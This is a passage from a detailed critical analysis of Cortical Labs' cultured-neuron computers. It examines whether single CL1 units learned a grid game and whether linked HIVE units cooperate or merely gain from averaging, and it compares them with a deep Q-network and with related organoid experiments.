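But 10 per cent is far below the 33 per cent that random choices would give. The cell-free chips were probably repeating one action most of the time. A character that always goes forward, for instance, soon gets stuck against a barrier. Living neurons produce varied activity, so they could easily beat this control without learning anything.

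As another control, the researchers reused the recordings of the top runs but changed which region stood for which action. The three regions can be matched to the three actions in five ways other than the one used in the runs. Under these five assignments, the average share of correct moves in the top 1 per cent fell from 32.1 per cent in the first episode to 29.4 per cent in the last. Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the correct assignment of regions.

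However, this fall is a matter of arithmetic. For any sensor value and any recorded response, exactly two of the six assignments make the response correct. The six percentages must therefore add up to 200, and the average for the five wrong assignments is always

(200 − percentage under the real assignment) / 5

In the last episode this gives (200 − 52.8) / 5 = 29.4, which matches the published figure. Any rise in the real score lowers the control by a fifth as much, so the control would have fallen in the same way even if the top runs had only been lucky.

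When the researchers swapped only left and right, the share of correct moves still rose by 2.2 percentage points per episode, compared with 3.3 under the real assignment. They attribute the improvement mainly to going forward at the right moments. This fits the feedback rule, since only forward moves could earn the regular bursts. If the top cultures learned something, it was mostly to go forward when the food was ahead.

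### Could choosing the best runs create the trend?

The study describes its top group as the best settings, but the group appears to consist of the best individual runs, where a run is one culture playing all five episodes once with one setting. With 64 settings, four repeats and five cultures, there were 1,280 runs. The percentages for the top 1 per cent all fit a total of 392 moves per episode, which is 14 runs of 28 scored moves each. Those for the top 5 per cent fit 63 runs in the same way. Fourteen and 63 are about 1 and 5 per cent of 1,280.

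That matters because the best of 1,280 runs will look good even if no culture learns. If every move were a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right, the luckiest 1 per cent of runs would average about 44 per cent correct over 140 scored moves. The real top group averaged 40 per cent over its five episodes. The researchers selected runs by reward, not by correct moves, so luck would have helped somewhat less than this calculation implies, but it could still account for much of the group's average.

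Luck of this kind cannot explain the trend, though, because it would raise all five episodes equally. Selection can produce a rising line only if the runs also drift, meaning that a culture's responses shift gradually for reasons unrelated to the task. Neurons may tire under stimulation, for instance, or become more excitable. If all runs start at about the same level and then drift, some up and some down, those that drift up will have the highest total scores. Selecting runs by total score will therefore give a top group that improves and a bottom group that gets worse.

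Both patterns appear in the data. The bottom 1 per cent fell from 21 to 16 per cent correct, and the larger bottom groups declined too. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that these cultures were changing, but in a direction that didn't suit the task. This reading is reasonable, but it weakens their case, because if cultures can get worse by drifting without learning, some can also get better that way.

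The top group did rise more steeply than the bottom group fell, which simple drift would not predict. But a character that faces the food from several squares away can make several correct forward moves in a row, so a small shift towards going forward may have a large effect on the score.

The statistical tests do not settle the question. They compare the trend in the top group with the trends in the bottom group, the cell-free chips and the reassigned regions, and most of the differences are highly significant. But the researchers formed the top and bottom groups by score, and the tests do not correct for this. The tests also treat runs as independent, although all of the runs came from five cultures. If most of the 14 best runs came from one unusually good culture, the result would be about that culture.

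Two calculations with the existing data would help distinguish learning from luck. The first is the average trend over all 1,280 runs, since the published figures cover only the top and bottom tenths. Random drift should cancel out in that average, while learning should leave an upward trend. For the second, the researchers could choose the best settings from two of the four repeats and measure the trend in the other two, where those settings would no longer benefit from the earlier luck.

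### Do the results carry over to other cultures?

The study has one real safeguard against luck. Zhou and colleagues found the 64 promising settings with one set of sixteen cultures, then saw learning in another set with a different mix of cells. The settings therefore didn't suit only the quirks of the first set, and luck in the first stage cannot have produced the high scores in the second.

But the researchers selected again within the second stage, when they named the twelve settings and when they picked the top runs. The evidence of learning comes from the results left after this second selection. They also changed the electrode layout and the game length between the stages, so comparing scores across them does not show how well the settings transferred. A stronger test would fix the twelve settings in advance, try them on new cultures and report every run.

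Like the Pong experiment, the study lacks a control in which living cultures receive feedback unrelated to their moves. Its controls use either no cells or recorded activity.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that how far the results extend to other tasks is still an open question. They tested one game with a single three-valued input. Nield reports that Cortical Labs has also used cultured neurons to direct a robot dog to a target on a simple map, but gives no scores.

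### Do rest periods help?

The cultures that played five short episodes scored higher than those that made the same number of moves, 150, without a break. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cultures perform better when learning is spread out. Rest could plausibly help, because changes in neural connections can take minutes or longer to develop.

The two groups differed in more than rest, however. They used different cultures, only five in each group, and cultures vary a great deal. The short episodes also all started from the same random seed, a number that determines where the food appears, so the character faced the same sequence of food positions each time. The long game did not restart the sequence.

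The two versions also differed in how often the software measured each region's usual activity. With rests, it did this before each of the five episodes, but in the long game it did so only once, before the first move. If a region became generally more active during those 150 moves, the decoder would increasingly favour that region's action, whatever the sensor value. Measuring again before each episode corrected for such shifts, so the cultures with rests may have scored higher partly because the software read their activity more accurately. A fair comparison would use the same cultures for both versions and measure their usual activity equally often.

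It is also unclear how long the cultures' learning lasts. They rested for two minutes between episodes and two minutes between trials. If learning survives the breaks between episodes, it should be able to survive the breaks between trials, and a culture that had just done well should start its next trial at a higher level. Zhou and colleagues say they cannot rule out such carry-over. They varied the order of the settings so that no value would consistently benefit from coming later, but the first episode of a trial was rarely a culture's first experience of the game. On average, each of the 26 cultures spent more than 150 hours in the study. Longer breaks between trials, with some trials repeating the previous setting, would show how long an improvement lasts.

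### How much do runs differ?

Results varied widely even among the 64 shortlisted settings. In the last episode, the top tenth of runs averaged 42 per cent correct and the bottom tenth 24 per cent, which is worse than random choice. Some of that gap reflects the selection by score, but it also gives an idea of what a user of a single CL1 can expect. A good setting makes a good run more likely but does not guarantee one. A group of units can correct its members' mistakes only if they do not all make the same ones, so anyone combining several units would need to know whether the poor runs fail in the same way.

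## How were the CL1s linked, and what did they score together?

In the grid game, linked CL1s scored up to twice as much as the best single unit, and in a separate test seven of them together recognised symbols almost without error. It is much less clear how Cortical Labs linked them, because press reports give the scores but very little of the method, and no paper on HIVE itself appears to have been published by early December 2026.

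The press reports also depend on one another, so their agreement on the figures does not confirm that the figures are correct. Thompson's *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026), published on 27 October, was one of the first accounts. MATR's *Linking 15 Biological Computers Surpasses Conventional AI Performance* (2026) is a short summary of that article, and both Andrés and WATTBA cite it.

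### The reported scores

| Test | Who decided | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol recognition | Before linking | About 80% accuracy |
| Symbol recognition | Seven linked units | 99% accuracy |
| Grid game | Best single unit | 40% of the maximum score |
| Grid game | Several units, voting on each move | About 70% of the maximum score |
| Grid game | Specialist groups of units | About 80% of the maximum score |

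In the symbol test, linking seven units cut the error rate from about 20% to 1%. The reports don't give the number of symbols, which partly determines how impressive this result is. Guessing would be right half the time with two symbols and a tenth of the time with ten. The culture that Schottlender and colleagues tested was also much less accurate with four handwritten digits than with two.

The precision of the score also depends on the number of trials. If the linked units got 99 out of 100 symbols right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 94.6 per cent to almost 100. With 990 out of 1,000, it would run from about 98.2 to 99.5 per cent.

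It is also unclear why the company used seven units and how it chose them. Fifteen units can form 6,435 sets of seven. The 99 per cent is a fair result if the researchers fixed the set in advance, but it is partly luck if they chose the set after seeing that it did well. The reports also don't explain whether the 80 per cent was the average of the seven units or the score of one of them.

A score of 40 per cent of the maximum in the grid game does not mean that 40 per cent of the moves were correct. The reports mention "several" units voting and "groups" of specialists but give no numbers, so it is unclear whether any reported score came from all fifteen CL1s.

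The game sounds like the one Zhou and colleagues used for single cultures, and the scores are consistent with that. In their version with five short episodes, cultures earned 1.25 times as much as the DQN. The HIVE figures give the same ratio, with 40 per cent for the best single unit and about 32 for the DQN. This may be a coincidence, but if the company took both figures from the earlier study, it did not test single and linked units side by side. The two could then differ in cells, age and settings as well as in the linking.

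### What does "linked" mean?

The cultures sit in separate machines, so nerve fibres can't grow between them. Any signals between them have to go through software, which can already stimulate a CL1 and read its spikes. Cortical Labs also offers customers a way to run their own code on an array of CL1s, according to its product page, *Cortical Cloud*.

The simplest way to link the units is to combine only their outputs. Every unit receives the same information about the task and produces an answer, and a program merges the answers into one. Zhou and colleagues already combined the scores of several CL1s, so combining their moves instead would be a modest change. According to the reports, the units behind the 70 per cent result decided together which moves to make, which fits this design.

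Even then, there is more than one way to count the votes. Take an invented example with three units, in which the figures show how far the spike count in each response region lies above or below its usual level:

| Unit | "Left" region | "Forward" region | "Right" region | The unit's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10% | +4% | 0% | Left |
| B | +8% | +5% | −2% | Left |
| C | −3% | +36% | −1% | Forward |
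| Average | +5% | +15% | −1% | Forward |

If each unit has one vote, the character turns left by two votes to one. If the program averages the activity first, unit C's strong response outweighs the other two and the character goes forward. *Co-Evolved Spiking Neural Network Ensembles via Marginal Contribution Fitness* (2026), a study of artificial networks that communicate in spikes, uses averaging to balance a pole on a cart. Each network estimates the value of every possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest average. HIVE's method for combining responses is not public.

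A program could also give some units more weight than others and adjust the weights based on which units tend to be right. Part of the learning would then happen in the program. The *Doom* demonstration raised the same doubt about a single CL1, but in that case people could at least check the published code.

A closer link would feed one culture's output into another. For example, a program could count the spikes in a region of culture A and turn the count into a pulse frequency for culture B. Culture B would then respond to culture A's activity as well as to the game. At the best settings from the single-unit study, waiting for a second culture to respond to the first would add at least two seconds to every move.

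It is unclear from the reports whether HIVE passes signals directly between cultures. According to WATTBA, the researchers now want to find out how cells in the linked machines pass signals and feedback to one another, which sounds as if signals already pass between cultures. The company must know whether its own software sends them, so the researchers are presumably asking what the signals do or how best to send them. But WATTBA may be loosely describing cultures that influence one another only through the game. If units vote on a character's moves, each vote can change the character's position and therefore the input all the other units receive next.

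Conventional software coordinates HIVE, because some program has to collect the spikes, work out the joint move and send the next round of pulses. Andrés describes a hive with no visible leader, and it may be true that no single culture is in charge.

### What feedback did each unit receive?

When several units decide together, the designers have to choose whether to base the feedback on the group's move or on each unit's own. The reports do not specify which option the designers chose.

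Suppose the program in the example above averages the activity, so the character goes forward and gets closer to the food. With shared feedback, all three units would receive the regular bursts that serve as a reward, including A and B, whose activity had favoured turning left. If the feedback works as intended, it would strengthen the wrong response in two of the three cultures. This might even out over many moves, but a poor unit in a good group would regularly receive rewards for moves its own activity had not favoured.

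With individual feedback, each unit would receive pulses based on its own choice. This is easy in a simulated world because the program can calculate what would have happened if the character had turned left instead. The units would then learn separately and act as a group only when making a decision.

The company may also have let each unit practise alone and linked them only for the test. The three designs would lead to different conclusions about HIVE, because the group could change what a culture learns only if the cultures shared feedback or signals passed between them.

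### Who divided the work?

The linked units reportedly appeared to divide a task efficiently among themselves, although the researchers had not taught the cells to do so. Kagan compares this with a brain, which distributes information across specialised areas, and with a beehive, in which each bee has its own job.

In the grid game, however, both WATTBA and Edwards report that the researchers divided the task between specialist groups. This arrangement scored 80 per cent, so the highest score seems to come from a division of labour that people designed, at least in outline. The spontaneous division must have occurred elsewhere, or within the limits the researchers had set, such as in which units ended up doing which part.

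The reports do not name the parts either. The single-unit version of the game needs only three rules, so each action may have had its own group. A "left" group would then only have to signal whether the food was on the left, which is easier than choosing among three moves. The researchers could have assigned units to groups at random, or tested them first and put each where it did best. Testing first would make use of existing differences between the cultures.

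HIVE reportedly also played a game similar to Pong, in which the units came to share control of the paddle without being programmed to. WATTBA and Edwards mention only the other two tests. If the account is right, this is the clearest example of a division of labour that nobody designed, but it could have arisen without the cultures adapting to each other. Cultures differ from the start in where they are most active, and in the original Pong experiment the location of the activity steered the paddle. If a program adds up the activity of two cultures, one may do most of the upward steering and the other most of the downward steering from the first minute.

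To show that the link gave the units their roles, the researchers would need to measure each unit's role at the beginning and end, and compare the results with units that played alone for the same time. They could also swap the regions that stand for "up" and "down" halfway through. Units that had adapted to one another should gradually settle into a new division of roles, while units with a fixed bias would keep producing the same activity and move the paddle the wrong way.

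### Does HIVE keep working when a culture fails?

According to WATTBA, the team considers HIVE more stable than a single culture because the other cultures compensate when one performs poorly and keep working when one stops responding. Thompson's summary also credits the system with improved resilience, while Edwards writes only that it "could" continue. None of the three describes a test with a unit switched off or gives a score with a unit missing. They also don't give scores from different days, which would show whether linked units vary less than single ones.

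Carrying on is also easy, because a program that collects votes will keep producing moves as long as one unit still responds. The important measure is how much the score drops.

The study of artificial spiking networks measures this directly. It compares the average reward *R* of a group of three networks with the reward of the same group when network *i* is left out:

contribution of *i* = *R*(*i*, *j*, *k*) − *R*(*j*, *k*)

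If three units scored 70 per cent together and two of them scored 66 per cent without the third, the third would contribute 4 percentage points. A negative contribution would mean the group scores higher without that unit.

Cortical Labs could do the same with HIVE fairly easily. The symbol test might not need a new experiment. If the units answered independently and the company saved their answers, it could calculate the accuracy of all 127 possible groups of the seven units, including each unit alone. The grid game would need new runs, because a missing vote can send the character down a different path. At six to twelve seconds per move, a game of 150 moves takes 15 to 30 minutes. Playing one game without each of the fifteen units in turn would take about four to eight hours, though reliable results would need several repeats.

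The effect of a failure probably depends on how the units work together. With voting, every unit does the same job, so losing one should matter little. Specialist groups, the arrangement with the highest score, may be less resilient. If the whole group responsible for left turns stopped working, the character might never turn left unless the software reassigned the work.

A silent unit may also do less harm than a faulty one. The software can easily detect that a culture has stopped firing and ignore it. A culture that keeps firing but no longer responds to the task would still be counted in the vote, and only its poor record would reveal the fault.

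### Is there a paper on HIVE?

All the results in the paper by Zhou and colleagues, including the search through 1,296 settings, come from single units. The paper is easy to mistake for a report on the linked units because it concerns a similar game and its revised version appeared in the month of the HIVE presentation. The 25 per cent lead over the DQN in the headline of Antipov (2026), *Живые нейроны обошли ИИ на 25%. Для победы пришлось перебрать 1296 настроек*, also comes from single units. This Russian report came out a week after the conference and does not mention HIVE.

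Zhou and colleagues wrote that they would soon release the data and code for that study. The release would help outsiders check how single units behave, but to judge HIVE they would also need the program that combines the units and the record of what each unit did on each move.

According to the press reports, the company next plans to study how signals and feedback travel between the linked machines and to test whether more connections improve the results further. MATR takes "more connections" to mean a larger network, which would test whether more cultures help. The phrase could also mean more links among the same fifteen units, which would test whether communication between cultures helps. WATTBA adds that comparisons with other set-ups and other AI programs are needed to show how widely the advantage holds.

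## Does the gain come from cooperation or from averaging?

Averaging alone could explain most of the reported gain. A program that pools the answers of several cultures will usually beat a typical member of the group, even if the cultures have no effect on one another. Cooperation would require one culture to change how another responds in a way that raises the group's score. Thompson links the better results to the chips dividing tasks between them, but a group of separate units could produce similar scores.

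### Why pooling works without cooperation

The French mathematician Condorcet published the basic argument in 1785, in a work on majority decisions. Suppose the members of a jury all answer the same question, which has two possible answers. Each is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, so one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. If *p* is above one half, the majority vote of a jury of three or more is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the jury grows. If *p* is below one half, adding members makes the majority less accurate.

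Seven units that are each right 80 per cent of the time reach the correct majority whenever at least four of them are right. The probability that exactly *k* of the seven are right is

C(7, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(7 − *k*)

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units from seven. This gives 11.5 per cent for four correct units, 27.5 for five, 36.7 for six and 21.0 for all seven, or 96.7 per cent in total. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

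| Independent units, each 80% accurate | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% |
| 7 | 96.7% |
| 9 | 98.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% |
| 13 | 99.3% |
| 15 | 99.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few units. Pooling also helps only if the units are right more often than wrong. If seven units were each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be correct in only 29 per cent of cases.

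Machine learning uses the same effect in ensembles, which combine the answers of several programs. A random forest, for example, combines the votes of many simple decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. The trees never exchange information. Engineers randomise the training because voting helps only if the trees make different mistakes. Cultures already differ from one another without randomisation. A group of DQNs could also gain from voting, so it would be a fairer comparison for HIVE than a single DQN.

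### Does the symbol test need more than voting?

If the test used only two symbols, a majority vote among seven independent units, each 80 per cent accurate, would fall short of the reported 99 per cent. With more symbols, the vote would reach that figure because the wrong votes would be split among different symbols. Suppose three units choose the correct symbol and four are wrong. With two symbols, the wrong one wins by four votes to three. With ten, the four wrong votes will rarely agree, so three correct votes are usually enough.

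If every wrong symbol is equally likely and the program breaks ties at random, seven independent units reach 98.5 per cent by voting with three symbols, 99.1 with four and 99.7 with ten. Ordinary voting would therefore be enough to produce the reported score if HIVE's test had at least four symbols. Some symbols look alike, so real mistakes are less evenly distributed, and the true figure for voting would lie between these values and 96.7 per cent.

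Even with two symbols, the gap between 96.7 and 99 per cent is weak evidence of cooperation. It could be chance if the test had only a hundred or so trials. The starting accuracy of 80 per cent was also approximate, and a simple vote among seven units with 85 per cent accuracy would reach 98.8. The program may also have beaten a simple vote by giving more weight to reliable units or to strong responses.

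Voting would also explain some resilience. If one of seven units with 80 per cent accuracy stops responding in a two-way task, the remaining six still reach 94.2 per cent. The result is the same if the faulty unit guesses at random, but the group's accuracy falls to 90.1 per cent if that unit always gives the wrong answer. In this calculation, the other six units do not change their behaviour, so a group can keep working without the compensation between cultures that WATTBA reports. In *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) propose a framework for dividing computation between living cultures and AI, and they consider that such systems have yet to demonstrate reliable resilience.

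### How shared errors limit the gain

All these figures assume independent mistakes. If the units tend to fail together, pooling helps less. The effect is easiest to calculate for an average of scores. Suppose each unit's score has variance σ² and each pair of units has correlation ρ, which is 0 if their scores vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall in step. The sum of *n* scores then has variance *n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives

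variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

Averaging fifteen independent units reduces the variance to one fifteenth of a single unit's, and the standard deviation to 26 per cent. If the correlation between units is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.2 + 0.8/15 = 0.253, so the standard deviation falls only to 50 per cent. Fifteen such units are about as steady as four independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be no steadier than five independent units.

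The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, because Cortical Labs has not published the correlation between its cultures. But there are reasons to expect some correlation. The cultures may come from the same stem cells, receive the same batch of nutrient solution and respond to the same pulses. The feedback could also teach them the same bias. In the grid game that Zhou and colleagues describe, only forward moves could trigger the regular bursts. If this made every culture too ready to go forward, the result of a vote would be biased in the same way.

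Shared bad days would be a particular problem because Cortical Labs links units partly to even out day-to-day variation. Suppose seven units are each 90 per cent accurate on good days and 70 per cent on bad ones, with both equally common. If each unit has its bad days independently, all seven have a bad day together only once in 128 days on average, and the group averages 96.7 per cent in a two-way task. If they all have their bad days together, perhaps because of a problem with the nutrient solution, the group is 99.7 per cent accurate on good days and 87.4 per cent on bad ones, an average of 93.6.

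The symbol score suggests that the seven cultures rarely made the same mistakes, at least during the test. If they had all misread the same tenth of the symbols, no vote could have exceeded 90 per cent. But a test from a single day would not show whether the cultures tend to perform badly on the same days.

### Could voting explain the grid scores?

The grid game is harder to judge, because its score measures reward rather than the share of correct moves. In the best runs of the single-unit study, 53 per cent of the cultures' moves in the last episode were correct. Voting among seven independent units with that accuracy would raise the share to 72 per cent, if their wrong votes divided evenly between the other two actions. The reward could rise by a larger proportion, because the character often needs several correct moves in a row, and the chance of four in a row would increase from 8 to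 27 per cent.

Averaged over all five episodes, though, the same runs were only 40 per cent correct. At that level, a vote among seven units would raise the share of correct moves to 47 per cent. Voting might therefore explain all or only a small part of the rise from 40 to about 70 per cent of the maximum score, depending on how often each HIVE unit chose the correct move. Cortical Labs could settle much of this by publishing that figure.

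### The case for cooperation

Barros and colleagues offer a useful standard for what counts as cooperation, although they wrote it for a culture paired with an AI program. The culture must change what the program learns, the program must influence the culture, and both must adapt measurably because of the interaction. For two cultures, each would have to influence the other, and both would have to change in ways they would not have alone. The influence could pass through the game or through a direct link.

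Accuracy rose further, from about 70 to 80 per cent, with specialist groups. This is the best argument for cooperation from the scores, because a simple vote gives every unit the same job, but specialists can do better than a vote without adapting to one another. In an invented example, unit A chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time when the food is to the left and 50 per cent of the time otherwise. Unit B is equally good when the food is ahead, and unit C when it is to the right. If the three directions are equally common, each unit is right 63 per cent of the time, and a vote of all three is right about 75 per cent of the time. A program that always consults the best unit for the food's direction is right 90 per cent of the time.

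The program in this example can pick the best unit only if it has the food's position, and with that information it could steer the character itself. In the framework of Barros and colleagues, the coordinating layer assigns work and passes information along but does none of the task's computation. HIVE would fit this framework if every group received the same pulses and signalled only whether its own move was called for, but not if the software used the food's position to decide which group to use.

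The extra ten percentage points may also have come from the specialist groups having more units than the voting group, or better ones. The reports don't give the number of games or the spread of the scores, so it is unclear how much of the difference is luck.

Fixed differences between cultures could also explain how the units came to share the paddle in the Pong-like game. If each culture is equally likely to favour "up" or "down" from the start, two cultures will favour opposite directions half the time. In a group of seven, the chance that all favour the same direction is 1 in 64, so nearly every such group will contain some units that mostly steer up and others that mostly steer down.

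Finding two kinds of unit at the end of a game is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. A cooperating unit's role should depend on its partners. If a culture steers mostly up with one partner and mostly down with another, a fixed bias cannot fully explain its behavior.

### Three organoids that read Braille

An experiment at the University of Bristol shows how large a gain can be without cooperation. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* describes how the team slid a touch sensor on a robotic arm over the 26 letters of the Braille alphabet. The team recorded each letter ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings in all. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions and assigned each to one of an organoid's eight electrodes. The strength and timing of the touch in a region determined the number, strength, length and delay of the pulses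 at its electrode.

The team then counted the spikes at each electrode for half a second and trained a conventional classifier to identify the letter from the eight counts. Three organoids, tested separately, gave accuracies of 59, 62 and 67 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. When the classifier received all 24 counts, its accuracy rose to 83 per cent. Each organoid had received the same pulses on its own electrodes, without feedback. The researchers had not linked the organoids to one another, so only the classifier combined their responses.

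If the three organoids had made independent mistakes, a simple vote would have scored about 77 per cent, slightly less than the classifier did. The classifier could do better because it used the spike counts, which contain more information than three finished answers, and learned which combinations went with which letter. A group can therefore beat the voting formula without cooperating. In HIVE's symbol test, for example, a score above 96.7 per cent could come from a better program for reading the spikes.

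According to Parolari (2026), in *Científicos cultivaron pequeños cerebros humanos en un laboratorio*, the researchers do not yet know exactly why the combination helped. They hypothesize that the organoids respond to the same pulses in partly different ways, giving the classifier complementary information. They expect the benefit to shrink as further organoids largely repeat the responses already present. Weak or noisy organoids could even make classification harder, because the classifier would need more training data to learn to ignore them.

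The team also gave the classifier the stimulation pattern itself, without any organoid in between. Then it disturbed half of the channels in both versions:

| Disturbance | Stimulation pattern alone | Three organoids |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 83% |
| Gaussian noise | 55% | 83% |
| Uniform noise | 67% | 82% |
| Some values set to zero | 59% | 72% |
| Some values tripled | 65% | 68% |

Without disturbance, the organoids made almost no difference, since the pulses already contained enough information to identify most letters. With disturbance, the organoids did better every time. The Bristol researchers see this as evidence that the organoids make the system more robust. However, the three organoids gave the classifier three versions of the message, while the stimulation pattern gave it one. Extra versions can offset errors in any one of them, even if no living tissue is involved. A fairer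 comparison would give the classifier three copies of the stimulation pattern and disturb each copy separately.

### Organoids joined by nerve fibres

In other experiments, organoids do exchange signals. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks*, the researchers' own post on Springer Nature Communities, describes a device with small chambers, each holding one organoid, joined by narrow channels. The organoids' axons, the long fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, grow through the channels towards neighbouring organoids and form bundles. The researchers have joined two, three and four organoids, including in a loop, and call the result a "connectoid".

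Single organoids produced bursts of activity on their own. Once fibres joined the organoids, the bursts became coordinated across the network. With more organoids, the bursts became longer and travelled in waves. The researchers then used light to activate the organoids repeatedly in a fixed order for 12 hours. Afterwards, the network's spontaneous activity followed that order more often.

This is good evidence of interaction, because the bursts spread from one organoid to another. The change after the 12 hours suggests that experience can shape activity across several organoids. But the connectoids had no task, so the experiment does not show that joined organoids solve problems better than separate ones. The light also stimulated every organoid in the sequence, so each could have changed partly in response to the light it received.

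Coordination can make averaging less effective. When bursts spread through a whole network, the correlation ρ between its parts rises. If closer links raised ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 among fifteen units, the standard deviation of their average would rise from 50 to 73 per cent of a single unit's. If the extra connections that Cortical Labs plans to test carry signals between cultures, the benefit of sharing information will have to outweigh the loss from more correlated errors.

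### Which experiments would decide?

The most direct test is to combine recordings from cultures that were never linked. For the symbol test, the company could run seven units separately, on different days, with the same symbols, then feed their stored responses into the program that HIVE uses. If accuracy is again 99 per cent, the link added nothing to it. Using HIVE's own program matters because, as the Braille experiment shows, a good classifier can outperform a simple vote.

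Stored responses are harder to use in the grid game, because every move changes what the units receive next. But the sensor in the published version has only three values, so researchers could record each unit's response to each value many times, then play the game with responses drawn at random from those recordings. They should record each unit after it has practised alone for as long as the linked units practised together. Otherwise, the linked group might do better only because its members had more training.

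The researchers could swap the roles of the specialist groups in the grid game as well as the paddle game. For instance, the group that had signalled left turns could signal right turns instead. If the score dropped and then recovered, that would show learning but would not by itself show cooperation, so the researchers should try the same swap with units that practise separately.

A more specific test would be to replace one unit with another that is equally accurate alone but has never worked with the group. Under simple averaging, a replacement with the same pattern of mistakes would make no difference. If the original units had adapted to one another, the group should do worse until the new unit and the others adapt to each other.

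Removing a unit would measure how much it contributes and could also reveal cooperation. The Bristol team proposes doing this with its organoids, and also measuring how often pairs make the same mistakes. For HIVE, researchers could use the units' separate answers to predict how much the score should fall without one unit if the group only averages. They could then remove that unit and let the game continue with feedback. If the remaining units cooperate, they should take over the missing unit's part faster than units that practised alone, and their activity should show which of them did so.

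## Did HIVE outperform AI?

HIVE outscored one small AI program, a deep Q-network (DQN), in one game, and that program had probably had very little practice. In the grid game, HIVE's specialist groups reached about 80 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 40 per cent for the best single CL1 and about 32 per cent for the DQN. The best single CL1 therefore scored 1.25 times as much as the DQN, and linking units doubled the CL1's score. Pooling can help software too, so only the smaller gap, between the single CL1 and the DQN, compares neurons with a program on roughly equal terms.

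The symbol test doesn't support the claim that HIVE outperformed AI, because the press reports give no AI score for it. Conventional neural networks could already recognise handwritten digits from 0 to 9 with about 99 per cent accuracy in the late 1990s.

### What "AI" means in the headlines

According to Thompson's headline, the living computers "outsmart AI". Andrés, who cites that article, writes more carefully that they beat "an AI" in one test. Edwards points out that the results do not mean biological computers have outperformed every type of AI, and WATTBA is just as cautious. These cautions come from journalists, not from outside researchers who have repeated the comparison.

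In late 2026, most readers will take "AI" to mean the large models behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the reported comparison included none of them. These models write software and solve research problems in mathematics, and they can work on one task for hours. Given a description of the grid game, such a model could write a program that plays it well. A DQN is much more limited, because it starts with no knowledge and learns a single game by playing it.

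### How does a DQN learn?

A DQN learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Zhou and colleagues cite the version DeepMind published in 2015, which learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen images.

In the grid game, the estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the program expects if it takes action *a* when the odour sensor reads *s* and plays as well as it can afterwards. The estimates come from an artificial neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, are random at first. The program therefore begins by making many random moves to explore. After each move, it calculates a better estimate, called the target:

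target = *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new sensor value and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action from there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The program adjusts its weights to bring the old estimate closer to the target. As it learns, it explores less and takes the action with the highest estimate more often.

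Suppose the food is to the left and the program turns left. The turn brings no reward, but the sensor now reads "ahead", and the program has already learned that going forward from there is worth about 0.5. If γ is 0.9, the target for the turn is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the old estimate was 0.1, the program raises it toward 0.45. This is how it learns that a turn is useful for what it makes possible next.

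The cultures had no such help, because they received the same random pulses after a correct turn as after a wrong one. The DQN also received the exact size of each reward, whereas the type of feedback a culture received showed only whether the reward was above zero. The cultures had the harder task in this respect.

### The DQN in the grid study

The DQN that Zhou and colleagues tested against single cultures had one hidden layer of eight artificial neurons. If it received only the sensor value and produced one estimate for each of the three actions, it had 43 adjustable numbers. Its small size may not have been a handicap, because three rules are enough to play the game well.

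The researchers tuned the DQN by trying about 9,500 combinations of five settings, which controlled how strongly it reacted to errors, how often it trained, how often it updated the copy of the network that calculates the targets, how quickly it reduced its exploration and how much exploration remained at the end. They looked for the combinations that worked best within the cultures' interaction budget, the number of steps an agent may take while learning, so the DQN did not have to use settings meant for much longer training.

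However, the program learned from each experience only once. The 2015 version stored its experiences and trained repeatedly on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. A program that makes 150 moves and trains on each one twenty times can learn from 3,000 examples instead of 150.

Zhou and colleagues did not allow this reuse because the cultures went through each move only once. This makes the two procedures similar, but it also removes one of the main ways software gets more out of limited experience. It is also uncertain whether the cultures used each experience only once. In living brains, neurons in the hippocampus replay recent activity during rest, and the study did not test whether the cultures did something similar while resting between episodes.

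### Did HIVE's figures come from that study?

The reported 40 and 32 per cent may come from the single-culture study. Their ratio matches the study's five-episode result, and the company's researchers revised the study less than four weeks before they presented HIVE. The published information is not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

The press figures are rounded, which weakens the matching ratio as evidence. If the true scores lay between 39.5 and 40.5 per cent for the culture and between 31.5 and 32.5 per cent for the DQN, the ratio could be from 1.22 to 1.29. The text of the study gives ratios rather than absolute scores, so it cannot confirm the match. The labels also differ, since the press reports give 40 per cent as the score of the best single unit, whereas the study compares groups of top results. Neither Edwards nor WATTBA reports whether the company ran the DQN again for HIVE.

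If the company reused the old figures, the DQN that scored 32 per cent had made only 150 moves, and the linked units may have had more practice. If it ran a new test, it may have picked the best of fifteen units after seeing their scores. For example, if fifteen units averaged 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the best would score about 40 per cent, even though a typical unit would do slightly worse than the DQN. The average score of all the single units would therefore be more informative than the best score.

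### The case for the cultures

Cortical Labs' main argument is that neurons learn from less experience, and its website claims that its systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". The grid study gives some support to the claim about data. Under every setting that Zhou and colleagues tested, the DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to reach the score that the cultures had after five. The 2025 comparison with three learning programs in Pong also gives the claim some support.

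The cultures might also have improved further with more practice. Zhou and colleagues note that performance did not seem to have levelled off by the fifth episode, although the late jump makes it hard to predict how the cultures would have done in later episodes.

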